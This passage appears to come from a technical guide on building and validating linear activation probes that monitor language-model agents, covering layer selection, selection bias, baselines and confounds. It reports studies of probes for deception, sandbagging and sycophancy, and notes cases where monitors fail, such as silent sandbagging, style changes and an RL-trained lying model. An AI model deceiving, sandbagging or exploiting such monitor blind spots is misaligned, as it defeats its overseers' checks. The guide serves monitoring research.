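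## Choosing which layers to read

A builder can fit the same probe at any layer of an 80-layer model. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 for detecting high stakes, but a probe for another property or another model may work best at a different layer. Researchers usually compare layers across models by relative depth, which puts layer 40 of 80 at 50%.

### Early, middle and late layers

Before the first layer, the vector for the token `300` in the refund call depends only on the token itself, and after a few layers it may still contain little else. Attention in later layers can bring in the price of 30 euros from earlier in the text, and only then could a probe detect that the amount is too high. The last layers mostly write what helps predict the next token, here probably a closing bracket, because the model has to turn the stream into probabilities for that token. Information about the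 price may therefore be harder to read there than a few layers earlier.

So early layers tend to stay close to the words, middle layers combine context, and late layers prepare the next token. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, provide evidence about both ends of this sequence. They fitted linear probes for spelling to 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some probes read a word's own tokens in a sentence that asked nothing about it, such as "The word "cat" appears in this sentence." About 73% of the signal for the last letter was already in the tokens' initial vectors, before any layer had run. (The signal here is accuracy beyond what simpler facts about the word, such as its length, would allow.)

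Other probes read the final token of a prompt that asked for the last letter. Their accuracy rose briefly at about 10% depth in models of every size, then rose again in the second half of the network, much more so in larger models. The late rise fits the tendency of later layers to represent the next token, which here is also the answer, but Acharya and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted probes throughout nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks. Probes worked best at around 70% of the model's depth in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Alain and Bengio had found that probe errors fell with depth in image classifiers. The results are compatible because an image classifier's last layer is trained for the task the probe tests, whereas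 a language model's last layer is trained to predict tokens.

There are plenty of exceptions. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias on two small older models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. In the harder of its two test conditions, layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases, apparently because individual words revealed the bias. The last layer was never best. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports that its probes performed best at very early layers in Qwen3.5-9B, although whether an agent has encountered an injection seems to depend on context. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which covers properties such as truthfulness and sentiment, AUROC varied little from three-eighths of the depth onward.

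A probe's high score at a layer doesn't show that the model uses the property there. A probe at layer 50 may read a fact that layer 20 wrote, even if no later layer has used it. Acharya and colleagues cite several studies in which probes recovered the right answer while the model gave a wrong one. Interventions on the activations give better evidence of use. The best layer for intervention may differ from the best layer for detection, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the two separately.

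A monitor can work using information that the model ignores, as long as that information stays correlated with the harm. But that correlation can break when circumstances change, because the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the information.

### Tool-call errors in 18 models

Yeats and colleagues compared layers for a target close to the wrong refund. They gave 18 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, 750 tasks each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model has to turn a request into a correct tool call. An automatic checker marked each response as correct or assigned it one of six errors:

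- text that no program can parse
- an argument of the wrong type
- an invented tool or parameter
- a call when none was needed
- a missing parameter
- a plausible but wrong value, like the 300 euros

The researchers counted all six errors as positive cases. They fitted a separate logistic regression at every fifth layer, using the activation at the last token of the call, with 70% of the calls for training and 30% for testing. They skipped layers to save storage. At two bytes per coordinate, the activations for a single token take up 1.3 megabytes across the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. They also dropped models that got about a fifth or more of the calls wrong, which left 14 for the analysis.

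AUROC peaked in the middle to late layers and was about 0.06 higher on average for the 70B models than for those with around 8 billion parameters. At a threshold that catches 90% of errors, probes in the later layers of the 70B models also flagged about 34% of correct calls, and those on the smaller models flagged 50 to 60%, so using either to block bad calls would also block many correct ones.

Larger models are usually better at calling tools, but this does not appear to explain their advantage. Among the nine models of around 8B, tool-calling accuracy explained almost none of the variation in AUROC ($R^2$ = 0.005). Two larger models, CoALM-70B and the 14B phi-4, got only about 85% of calls right, yet their probes' AUROC was roughly 0.08 higher than that of the smaller group.

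Yeats and colleagues tested whether probes could recognise types of error that were missing from their training data. They trained some probes on wrong values, missing parameters and unparseable text, and tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types. They also did the reverse. AUROC exceeded 0.75 for many models in both directions. The 70B models scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher, and their middle layers did slightly better than the rest. The researchers conclude that the probes capture a fairly general representation of correctness.

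That may be right, but the accuracies they report leave room for a shortcut. These are the figures for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Tools in the task | Calls | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| One Python tool | 400 | 15 |
| A choice of Python tools | 200 | 10 |
| Java | 100 | 42 |
| JavaScript | 50 | 12 |

A probe that flagged only calls to Java or JavaScript tools would catch 54 of the 79 errors and wrongly flag 96 of the 671 correct calls, for an AUROC of 0.77. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives 0.78. A score of 0.80 is therefore much less impressive than it looks. This shortcut could also help a probe transfer between error types, if several types are concentrated in the same languages. It wouldn't obviously create a peak in the middle layers, because the programming language is probably easy to read at most depths. Testing the probes on Python calls alone would resolve much of this uncertainty.

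Training for tool use did not improve error detection and may have made it harder. Probes on general instruction-tuned models of around 8B parameters scored about 0.05 higher than probes on models fine-tuned for tools. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3, a tool-tuned model built on the same base. However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got nearly half its calls wrong, mostly through type errors, so its errors may have been easier to detect.

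The study's stated limits are substantial. The tasks are short and clearly specified, without the long contexts, extended conversations or ambiguous tools of real deployments. Some types of error have few examples. The researchers tested only linear probes on the last token in open-weight models. Because these models differ in many ways, the results on size and fine-tuning show only correlations.

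In earlier work on the same problem, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used only the last layer. They fed its activations at the function name, the arguments and the closing delimiter of each call to a small neural network. This probe's accuracy was 86% on GPT-OSS-20B, 74% on Qwen-7B and 73% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen-7B, labelling every call correct would have been 83% accurate. On GPT-OSS-20B, the probe caught 53% of the bad calls, while a check that sampled several calls and compared them caught 79%.

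Healy and colleagues compared ten ways of combining tokens and got almost identical results, but they tested only one layer. Yeats and colleagues suggest that the last layer may not be the best choice. The difference between the two studies' scores is weak evidence for this, because the models, tasks and probes all differ. The change in scores across layers within Yeats and colleagues' study is stronger evidence, though they didn't always test the final layer. In a 32-layer model, they stopped at layer 30.

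### How the best layer moves

A builder can look up the best depth once only if it is the same for every model. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, looked for the best depth in four sizes of Gemma 3, a family with a nearly uniform architecture. He fitted a probe at every layer, using factual questions and a system prompt that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers.

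| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Median best layer after resampling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 8 | 31% | 13 | 7 to 25 |
| 4B | 34 | 33 | 97% | 6 | 1 to 32 |
| 12B | 48 | 23 | 48% | 31 | 18 to 47 |
| 27B | 62 | 27 | 44% | 26 | 9 to 61 |

The best layer varies a lot between models, with no clear trend as they grow. The last two columns show why not to read much into this variation. Kumar resampled the examples many times and recorded the best layer each time, which ranged from layer 1 to layer 32 for the 4B model. AUROC was at least 0.998 at the best layer of every model, so many layers were probably close to perfect, and a few examples could determine which one ranked first. When he selected a layer again for a later experiment on the 27B model, he got layer 34 instead of layer 27.

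Kumar left the first 30% of layers out of the search for the best layer, because a probe there might only detect the difference between the two system prompts, but the resampling included all layers. His probes lost most of their accuracy when the models changed their writing style, so even a near-perfect score did not guarantee that he had found a good layer for monitoring.

The best layer also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Kumar had two further datasets, one of role-play and one of answers that contradict the model's beliefs, and each dataset had its own best layer. When he moved a probe's weights to the layer that suited another dataset, its mean AUROC on that dataset fell by 0.09 for the 12B model and 0.16 for the 27B model. This is unsurprising, since weights fitted at one layer needn't work at another. Refitting the probe at the new layer recovered only part of the loss.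 The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the averages in this experiment don't match those in the paper's transfer table. Still, there is no sign that a better choice of layer would have made the probes work across datasets.

### One layer or several

The simplest strategy is to choose one layer in advance. This needs no search, and it reduces performance only slightly if scores are flat over a wide range of depths, as they were in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In that paper, the layers used in the main experiments for Qwen and Gemma had average AUROCs within 0.004 of the best layer's.

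A preset depth doesn't always beat the last layer, though. When Odonnat and colleagues moved their probes from the last layer to 60% depth, accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points on average but fell by 1.1 points in the smallest Llama model. The average gain was 2.4 points when they also switched from the residual stream leaving the layer to the normalised vector that the feed-forward network takes as input. They chose this location after seeing results on the same benchmark, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new tasks. All 24 tasks are text classification with activations averaged over the tokens, which is quite different from detecting a bad tool call.

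The second strategy is to try many layers and choose the one that scores best on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of both the fitting and the final test. This adapts the choice to the model and target, but it needs enough labels to tell the layers apart. A fixed rule for ties makes the choice less arbitrary. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses difference-of-means probes and takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) also breaks exact ties in favour of the earlier layer.

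A third option is to combine layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues read activations at six fixed fractions of the model's depth, 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. In an 80-layer model, these are layers 24, 34, 44, 54, 64 and 72. Their simplest design fits a separate linear probe at each depth, turns each score into a probability and averages the results. It leaves out any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more (guessing gives a loss of about 0.69). All six layers met this threshold in every final probe.

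Averaging helps to the extent that the layers make different mistakes. If each of $k$ scores has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the noise in the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging scores from six layers reduces the standard deviation of the noise from $\sigma$ to 0.41$\sigma$ if the scores are independent. If their correlation is 0.8, which is plausible for layers that share one residual stream, it falls only to 0.91$\sigma$, a 9% reduction. Averaging may help mainly by protecting against picking a bad layer.

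A probe that reads all the layers jointly can do more. It could, for example, give opposite weights to layers 24 and 64. Because layers only add to the stream, the difference

$$h_{64} - h_{24}$$

is exactly what layers 25 to 64 wrote, and neither layer shows this separately. Hollinsworth and colleagues built two joint designs. One concatenates the six activations at each token before further processing, and the other is the axial probe, which attends across layers. When monitoring agents based on Kimi K3, the joint designs reached an AUROC of 0.98, while averaged linear probes reached 0.89. On the other large models, all the designs were within 0.05 of one another.

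The study isn't a clean test of one layer against several, because every probe read the same six depths. The joint designs also read more tokens and had far more parameters than the averaged linear probes. To find out whether extra layers help, a builder would need to compare a single-layer probe with a multi-layer probe that uses the same tokens and training data.

### How choosing the best layer inflates a score

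A common mistake is to fit a probe at every layer, score them all on the test set and report the highest score. Even if none of the probes has learned anything, the best of them will usually score above chance by luck.

For a useless probe tested on $m$ positive and $n$ negative cases, the standard error of the AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

With 50 of each, this is $\sqrt{101/30000}$, or about 0.058. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 useless layers would average about

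$$0.5 + 1.77 \times 0.058 \approx 0.60$$

The winner would score above 0.66 about one time in twenty. The table shows how this average changes with the number of cases and layers, assuming the layers are independent.

| Positive and negative cases | Standard error | Best of 16 useless layers | Best of 80 useless layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.058 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.029 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
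| 500 and 500 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Real layers are not independent, because each one starts from the stream the previous layer left. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the best of 16 useless layers would average about 0.55 with 50 cases of each kind, so the inflation would fall by more than half.

Published measurements of how much the selection method matters range from negligible to serious. Acharya and colleagues compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on separate data and found that accuracy differed by 0.001 to 0.019 across tasks, with 800 examples per task. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, choosing directions on one held-out split and reporting on another did not substantially change the results.

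The effect was much larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, not language. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, the intermediate layer chosen on test data appeared to beat the model's output, but the one chosen on validation data did worse than the output. Choosing a layer on test data can therefore exaggerate its score and change which depth appears best.

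Some papers openly report the layer that scores best on the test set, to describe how much the model represents. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* does this for its main results, and explains that they show the strongest readable signal, not the performance of a tested selection procedure. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) reports both kinds of result and calls choosing on test data "not a valid model-selection procedure". Such peaks tend to overstate how well a monitor would perform in use, especially when the test set is small.

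If the builder varies other settings as well as the layer, the search is larger than the number of layers suggests. For example, sixteen layers, six pooling rules and three penalties make 288 candidates. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) started from 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. It chose the best layer for each training dataset by AUROC on a single dataset, then tested the six selected probes further. The selection scores probably reflect some luck, so the later tests are more reliable.

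### A procedure for selecting layers

A builder can avoid this inflation by deciding in advance which data will choose the layer and which will measure the result.

1. **Divide the data first.** Keep related examples together, such as two versions of the same complaint, or the probe may recognise a case it has already seen. Acharya and colleagues never put the same word in both training and test data. If possible, take the test set from a different source, and include more than one source in the validation data. Otherwise the search may favour a layer where some accident of the training examples is easy to read.
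2. **Write down the candidates.** For an 80-layer model, every eighth layer from 24 to 72 is a reasonable start, with layer 48 as the preset choice and an average over all seven as the multi-layer one. Add earlier layers if the target depends on particular words. List the pooling rules and penalties as well.
3. **Choose on validation data.** Fit each candidate on the training set and compare the scores on the validation set. Then resample the validation examples to see how often the winner changes. If it changes often, keep the preset layer or the average. If a group of layers is clearly better than the rest, take the earliest of them.
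4. **Use nested cross-validation if labels are scarce.** Split the examples into several parts. For each part in turn, use only the others to fit the probes and choose a layer, then score the chosen probe on the part left out. The average of these scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer.
5. **Run the final test once.** Fix the layer, weights and pooling rule beforehand, and report this result even if another layer would have scored higher. A builder who sees a disappointing score and goes back to try another layer has turned the test set into validation data, and needs new examples for the next test.

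## Testing what the probe has learned

Suppose that a probe scores an AUROC of 0.95 for wrong refund amounts in the builder's final test. This score measures how well the probe ranks cases like those in the test set. People often draw broader conclusions from it, such as that the probe detects wrong amounts in general, or even that the agent knows the amount is wrong and pays it anyway, but each of these conclusions needs its own test.

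| Claim | How to test it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The activations predict the label | Compare the probe with shuffled labels, random directions and control tasks | The probe may read something that merely accompanies the label |
| The probe tracks the intended property | Use examples in which the property and its likely correlates come apart | The examples may leave some other correlate in place |
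| The model uses the property | Change the activations along the probe's direction and watch the behaviour | The direction may represent something other than what the label's name suggests |

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for models that control robots. If a red mug is the target in every training example, a probe for the target's position may just learn to locate the red mug, and so fail when the robot has to fetch something else.

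A monitor can work with information that the model ignores, so showing that the model uses what a probe detects matters less for monitoring than for claims about what the model knows or intends.

### Comparing the probe with chance

To measure how well a probe can do by fitting chance patterns, the builder randomly shuffles the training labels, refits the probe in the same way and scores it on the held-out examples. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores the procedure can reach when there is nothing to learn. If the builder chose the probe's layer by searching over several, each repetition has to include that search.

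*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) compares accuracy under true and shuffled labels for probes of whether someone sharing a finished project wants it recognised or evaluated. With 120 messages and two equally common labels, the highest accuracy under shuffled labels was between 0.56 and 0.61, depending on the layer. With the true labels, accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-3B and 1.00 at layer 24.

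The builder can also compare the probe with random directions, drawing perhaps 100 without using the labels and scoring the same examples along each. If many do nearly as well as the probe, the two groups of activations differ in many ways, as they did in Anthropic's insecure-code model, and the builder can learn little from the probe's direction about what separates the groups.

Shuffled labels and random directions can give very different baselines. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B to judge whether responses the models had written earlier were deceptive. Linear probes read the activations just before the verdict, and another language model supplied the labels by judging the same responses. The probes' AUROCs were mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. The 95th percentile of baseline scores was about 0.54 with shuffled labels, but between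 0.75 and 0.87 with random directions. The probes beat both baselines, but their lead over random directions was much smaller than their lead over chance (0.5).

A third comparison, the control task, measures how easily a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. "Cat" might always be a verb and "run" always a preposition. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

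$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it memorises far better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than one on the second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower. The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes the identity of each word easier for a probe to read.

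*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of these control tasks. They give "love" the same tag wherever it appears, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb. A probe therefore does best on a control task purely by memorising, and the task may look nothing like natural language. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised words, but not that it did so on the real task.

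The original control task doesn't apply directly to a monitor that scores whole conversations, because the same text rarely appears twice. But the same tools, templates and scenarios recur often. A builder could give each scenario a random label and check whether the probe predicts that label on further examples from the same scenario. If it does, the probe can memorise scenarios, and the real test set should contain only new ones.

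### Counting words in the same text

A probe that beats all these baselines may still be responding to particular words. A quick way to check is to train a classifier on word counts from the same text, using the same labels. A common version, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in most documents. The classifier doesn't use activations, and it captures word order only within short phrases.

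In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified with 63.6% accuracy which of ten emotions a text described. Guessing gives 10%, and a probe with shuffled labels reached 10.6%, so the emotions were clearly decodable. But a TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6%, so most of the improvement over guessing was available from the words alone.

How much the activations add depends on the property. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), on the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, TF-IDF scored 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes on Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 below on Llama-3.1-8B. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks, which often contain distinctive words. For sentiment it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations. Phrases such as "not bad" mislead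 a classifier that treats words separately.

When the two scores are close, the probe may still be using something deeper that happens to give the same answers. The builder can check by testing it on examples whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a request requires in this way. On the ordinary test set, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got 94% of requests fully right, and the text classifiers got 83 to 86%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe got 60% right and the text classifiers 36 to 39%. So the probe had learned something beyond the cues those classifiers used, but it lost about a third of its accuracy when the wording was misleading.

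*The Illusion of Intent* reports a far worse result for probes that detect malicious requests. After the researchers removed highly predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probe now ranked harmless requests above malicious ones almost every time, so the remaining text probably shifted its scores in the wrong direction. In a pilot study, training on pairs of harmless and malicious requests that shared vocabulary made the probes more robust.

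Matched pairs can also rule out word cues from the start. In each of Kwon's pairs, both messages ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening indicated whether the sender wanted praise or criticism. Kwon wrote eight different openings for each intent and tested the probe on openings left out of its training. A word-count classifier scored 0.48, no better than chance. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the label, the probe already scored 1.00 at layer 6. Without that cue, it scored 0.74 at layer 6 but still scored 1.00 at layer 24, as one would expect if the model works out the intent over several layers.

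One correlate remained, because the openings that asked for criticism contained an instruction, such as "be blunt", and the others did not. Kwon then wrote versions in which both kinds contained an instruction. The probes still scored 0.90 to 1.00 across four models, while word counts scored 0.69. This is good evidence that the probes tracked the intent, though it covers only the correlates that Kwon thought to vary.

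### Labels that coincide with something else

A word-count classifier is a useful baseline for a probe only if it is given the text that reveals the label. Kumar compared his deception probes on Gemma 3 with word counts, which scored about 0.48 to 0.56 while the probes were almost perfect. But the labels came from the system prompts, and the word counts presumably covered only the answers, so the gap may not be strong evidence of a hidden signal.

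Kumar's data allow a better check, because in 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly anyway. A probe that detected lies should have scored these examples lower than the ones in which the model lied. Kumar found no difference on the 4B and 27B models, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both groups. The probe was apparently detecting the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. That could still be useful, for example to find out that someone has given an agent deceptive instructions.

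The same confound is almost complete in ThoughtCrime, one of the datasets that Asad and colleagues used. It contains 100 ethically charged scenarios, which the models answered under five instructions. The judge flagged at most 1% of the responses as deceptive under the two instructions that didn't ask for a false answer, and 64 to 100% under the three that did. A probe that recognised only whether the instruction asked for a false answer would therefore get nearly every label right.

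The recognition probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 on ThoughtCrime, even though they were trained only on two other datasets, DeceptionBench and MASK. Asad and colleagues warn that this apparently excellent transfer could come from recognising the instruction rather than the deception, so they recommend relying on the lower scores from the training datasets. Those scores are better evidence but have some of the same problem, because on DeceptionBench the judge flagged 47% of Qwen's responses when the instructions didn't ask for a falsehood and at least 90% when they did.

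They then applied the same probes to the activations from when the models originally wrote the responses. Each comparison used two responses to the same scenario, only one of which the judge had flagged. The probes trained only on final answers ranked the flagged response higher in 66 to 69% of pairs. Many random directions did better, with a 95th percentile of 73% for Qwen and 82% for GPT-OSS. On GPT-OSS, the probes separated responses written under different instructions about as well when both had the same deception label as when the labels differed. So there was no evidence that the models represented their deception along this direction as they wrote.

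Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that confounded labels can also make a model seem to hide the truth. In Jayabahu's game, a system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Among ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer that the task requires, so a probe fitted there could learn either. On rival trials they are always opposites, which means that any given set of scores satisfies

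$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials and 0.994 for the required answer. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was about to give, so its low score for the truth doesn't show that the model had erased the truth or learned to conceal it.

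A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy the model kept. Even so, the result shows that the activations still contained the information.

The same ambiguity can distort comparisons between prompts. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes fitted separately for each prompt on ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted once on another prompt, scored 0.875 to 1.000. Anyone tracking a model across prompts or versions should use a fixed probe alongside the refitted ones, because a drop in a refitted probe's score may come from the new fit.

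### Removing the text that gives the behaviour away

Sometimes the property a probe is meant to detect is explicit in the transcript. A system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the chain of thought may describe a plan to do so. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo, Neelappa and Raval, 2026) measured how much linear probes depend on such text when detecting sandbagging, sycophancy and bias.

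They scored the probes first with the revealing text available, then again after filtering out the tokens that contained it, such as the system prompt or the chain of thought. Filtering lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, according to the abstract of the ICML 2026 version. An earlier version gave a range of 0.10 to 0.30. Tests of monitors that read a model's output usually filter out such text, so a probe tested without filtering has an easier task.

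They also trained model organisms, which are models built to show a chosen behaviour for research. These models showed the behaviour without putting it into words.

| Behaviour | AUROC with revealing text | AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The sandbagging probe was therefore no better than guessing when the model didn't mention what it was doing. However, this comparison changes the model as well as the text. A model trained to sandbag may use a different internal mechanism from one prompted to sandbag, and that alone could make a probe fail. The filtering test changes less at once, so it better measures how much the probe depends on the text.

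Anyone repeating the test has to choose whether to filter the revealing tokens from the probe's input or from the model's. If only the probe skips them, later activations can still contain information that attention has carried forward from them. Deleting the tokens from the model's input prevents this, but the model may then behave differently and no longer show the behaviour the probe is meant to detect.

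Boxo and colleagues' study shows that a linear probe's good score on transcripts with revealing text is weak evidence of how it will do without that text. It doesn't show that probes always need textual evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues' largest probe did well on denials of a hidden goal without the chain of thought, though it had a far more elaborate design and a different target, falsehood.

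A probe that relies on what the agent writes can still be a useful monitor, provided that the cases it meets in use contain the same kind of written evidence. If the refund agent writes that it plans to overpay a customer, the shop wants an alarm whether the probe picked up the written plan or something beyond the text. But a transcript monitor could catch those cases too, and a major reason for reading activations is to catch the cases in which the agent writes nothing suspicious.

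The reply doesn't work for a claim about hidden states. A probe that detects an instruction to sandbag shows only that the activations encode that instruction. Reporting the score both with and without the revealing text would let readers judge the monitor and the claim separately.

### Eight changes of style

A probe can also depend on a model's writing style. Kumar tested this by asking Gemma 3 to answer in eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The probes had been trained only on ordinary answers. Their mean AUROC across the styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B, so the probe on the largest model did no better than chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models following the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the small differences in wording that the probe had learned.

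He then retrained the probes for the 4B and 27B models on ordinary answers plus four of the styles, and tested them on all eight. The 27B results were:

| Style | Ordinary training, layer 27 | Ordinary training, layer 34 | Retrained on four styles, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate (used in retraining) | 0.544 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Formal academic (used) | 0.482 | 0.876 | 1.000 |
| Robotic (used) | 0.429 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
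| Poetic (used) | 0.487 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Shakespearean (new) | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike (new) | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang (new) | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic (new) | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |

Kumar's table only partly supports his conclusion that narrow training data caused the fragility and that more varied data fixes it. He chose a new layer for the retraining experiment, and at that layer the probe with ordinary training already averaged 0.921 on the four new styles. Retraining raised that mean to 0.983, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the jump from 0.485 suggests. The ordinary 4B probe also averaged about 0.91 in the second experiment, compared with 0.759 in the first, and the paper doesn't explain that difference.

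The probes at layers 27 and 34 were both close to perfect on ordinary answers, and only the change of style showed that one was far more robust. Someone building a probe could therefore include several styles in the validation data when choosing a layer, and keep other styles for the final test.

The retrained probe may be robust to style only because it has learned to recognise the instruction to lie in any style. Kumar thinks the equal scores for successful and failed lies support this explanation.

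### Carrying a probe over to new data

New datasets are a demanding test because they change many things at once, including topics, formats and the reasons for deceiving, but a failure alone doesn't show which change caused it. Kumar's 27B probe for instructed factual lies scored 0.147 on answers from MASK, far below chance. A probe trained on MASK scored 0.402 on the instructed lies.

Such a failure could mean that the two kinds of deception have nothing in common internally, or the activations may contain a shared signal that the probe missed because another feature separated its training examples more easily. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on sandbagging and on two versions of the insider-trading scenario.

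They split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, and kept the top 100. They then searched for a small set of components on which a probe, still trained only on role-play, did best on the new data. Sets of 8 to 15 components were enough for large improvements. Because the search used labels from the new data, it shows that these improvements are possible, but not that a builder without such labels could achieve them.

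Yoo and Skapars used a language model to select components without new labels. They showed it the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and it described the contrast and rated how likely the contrast was to generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs.

| Test set | All coordinates | 19 chosen components | Components chosen with labels from the test set | Probe trained on the test set's own kind of data |
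|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the first and third columns of scores for the insider-trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging. On the other insider-trading test, the ordinary probe scored 0.874, which left little room to improve. Choosing 19 components by variance alone did much worse on the two harder tests, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer dimensions.

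More puzzlingly, the components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full set of coordinates. The features that best separate the training examples may also be the most specific to them. This fits the other evidence in this section, but the study used one model, one layer and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars also didn't intervene on any component, so the language model's descriptions of what the components represent remain guesses.

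A model can change too, and training it against a probe can make that probe less reliable.

### Changing the activations

Everything so far concerns what a probe can read. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs. One method is ablation, which removes whatever lies along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Here, $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. If the probe reads wrong refund amounts and the agent normally corrects some of them, ablation should stop it from doing so, provided that the agent relies on this direction. The other method is steering, which adds the direction instead:

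$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

A larger $\alpha$ pushes harder, and a negative one pushes the other way. Both methods need a comparison with random directions, since any large enough disturbance changes what a model does.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating the direction of a truth probe at layer 20 changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing random sets of learned features changed it on 0.7%. This shows that the direction affects the model's behaviour, although on most statements the model behaved the same without it.

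Steering and ablation can give different results. A forum post, *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, compares them for directions linked to refusal and sycophancy in several model families. Steering changed behaviour in every case, but ablation often failed. On Gemma-2, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal moved the refusal rate by 3 percentage points the wrong way, whereas removing the logistic regression direction worked. For sycophancy on Llama-3, removing the difference-of-means direction worked, but removing the logistic regression direction had no effect.

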